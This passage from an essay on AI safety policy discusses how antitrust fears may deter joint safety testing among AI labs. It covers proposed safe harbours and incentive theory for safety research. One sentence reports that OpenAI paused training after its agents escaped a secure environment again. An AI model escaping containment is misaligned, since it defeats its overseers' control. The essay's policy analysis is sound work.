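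Antitrust law could also discourage much less drastic cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of an investigation may deter laboratories from running joint safety tests, sharing information and pooling resources, even when the benefits are clear. The legal website Lawfare makes the same point about cautious companies. The International Center for Law & Economics gives the example of a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only models they had already released. Worries about antitrust law may prevent them from doing the same with unreleased models, where a warning would be more useful.

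This harm is hard to measure because nobody records the tests that companies decided not to propose. Companies can also use the law as an excuse to withhold information.

The remedies on offer differ mainly in how much freedom they would give the companies.

| Proposal | Who supports it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow government waiver for some safety conversations | Amodei | Senator Josh Hawley has ruled out any exemption for such powerful companies |
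| "Safe harbours", rules that specify which kinds of cooperation are legal | Felstead's subject, and a remedy discussed by Lawfare | Someone must decide where safety ends and commercial planning begins |
| Starting safety work without waiting for an exemption | Altman | The companies remain open to lawsuits |

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that generally favours free markets, asked federal regulators in May for safe harbours covering AI safety and cybersecurity. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked its contributors whether existing antitrust law leaves room for cooperation on safety or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance.

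Safe harbours for joint testing seem the most promising of these remedies. When two laboratories test each other's models, customers lose nothing obvious and may get safer products. An agreement to delay those products is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent, so a legislature or regulator should impose any delay. That is currently difficult in the United States, because President Trump has rejected calls for regulation and his administration wants American laboratories to stay ahead of China.

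China is also a problem for any agreement that covers only American companies. Amodei had argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. A modest slowdown might still leave the American companies ahead, but nobody knows how large their lead is or how long it would last.

### The case for leaving incentives alone

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, a bonus for measurable work can also increase effort on work that is hard to measure, if doing the first makes the second easier. For example, a teacher who has taught pupils to read fluently may find it easier to teach them to think about a text. The school should then pay a larger bonus for test scores than it would if the two jobs simply competed for time.

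Safety research in AI sometimes depends on earlier work to make systems more capable. Christiano and Leike could test their method of learning from human choices on Atari games because laboratories had already built programs to play them. The agents that reduced ten safety faults ran on a general-purpose model, and they were useful largely because Anthropic had made that model good at programming and research. A laboratory that had moved its best people from general models to safety in 2024 might have made less progress on those ten faults by now.

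Laboratories also have their own reasons to be careful. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped from a secure environment again. The company did not need a bonus scheme to prompt the pause. New rewards could make matters worse, because researchers who already care about safety might start working to raise their scores. The plaintiffs in the antitrust case make a related argument that a competitive market allows companies to act responsibly.

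This case is strongest for faults that a program can measure. Better models have made progress on those faults easier, but they have not brought comparable progress in judging research. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at general tasks, scored near chance on their test. If that continues, the safety problems that nobody can score will fall further behind as models improve. A company can also justify a halt in training to investors much more easily after an escape, which outsiders can see, than it can justify months spent looking for a danger that may not exist.

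A laboratory that leaves its incentives alone may still have strong ones. If it gives the people behind a famous proof more computing power, promotions and public credit, it already has a bonus scheme. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for fixed pay works only if the employer also removes the bonus for the measured job. A laboratory that decides not to add rewards for safety therefore still has to decide how large its existing rewards should be.
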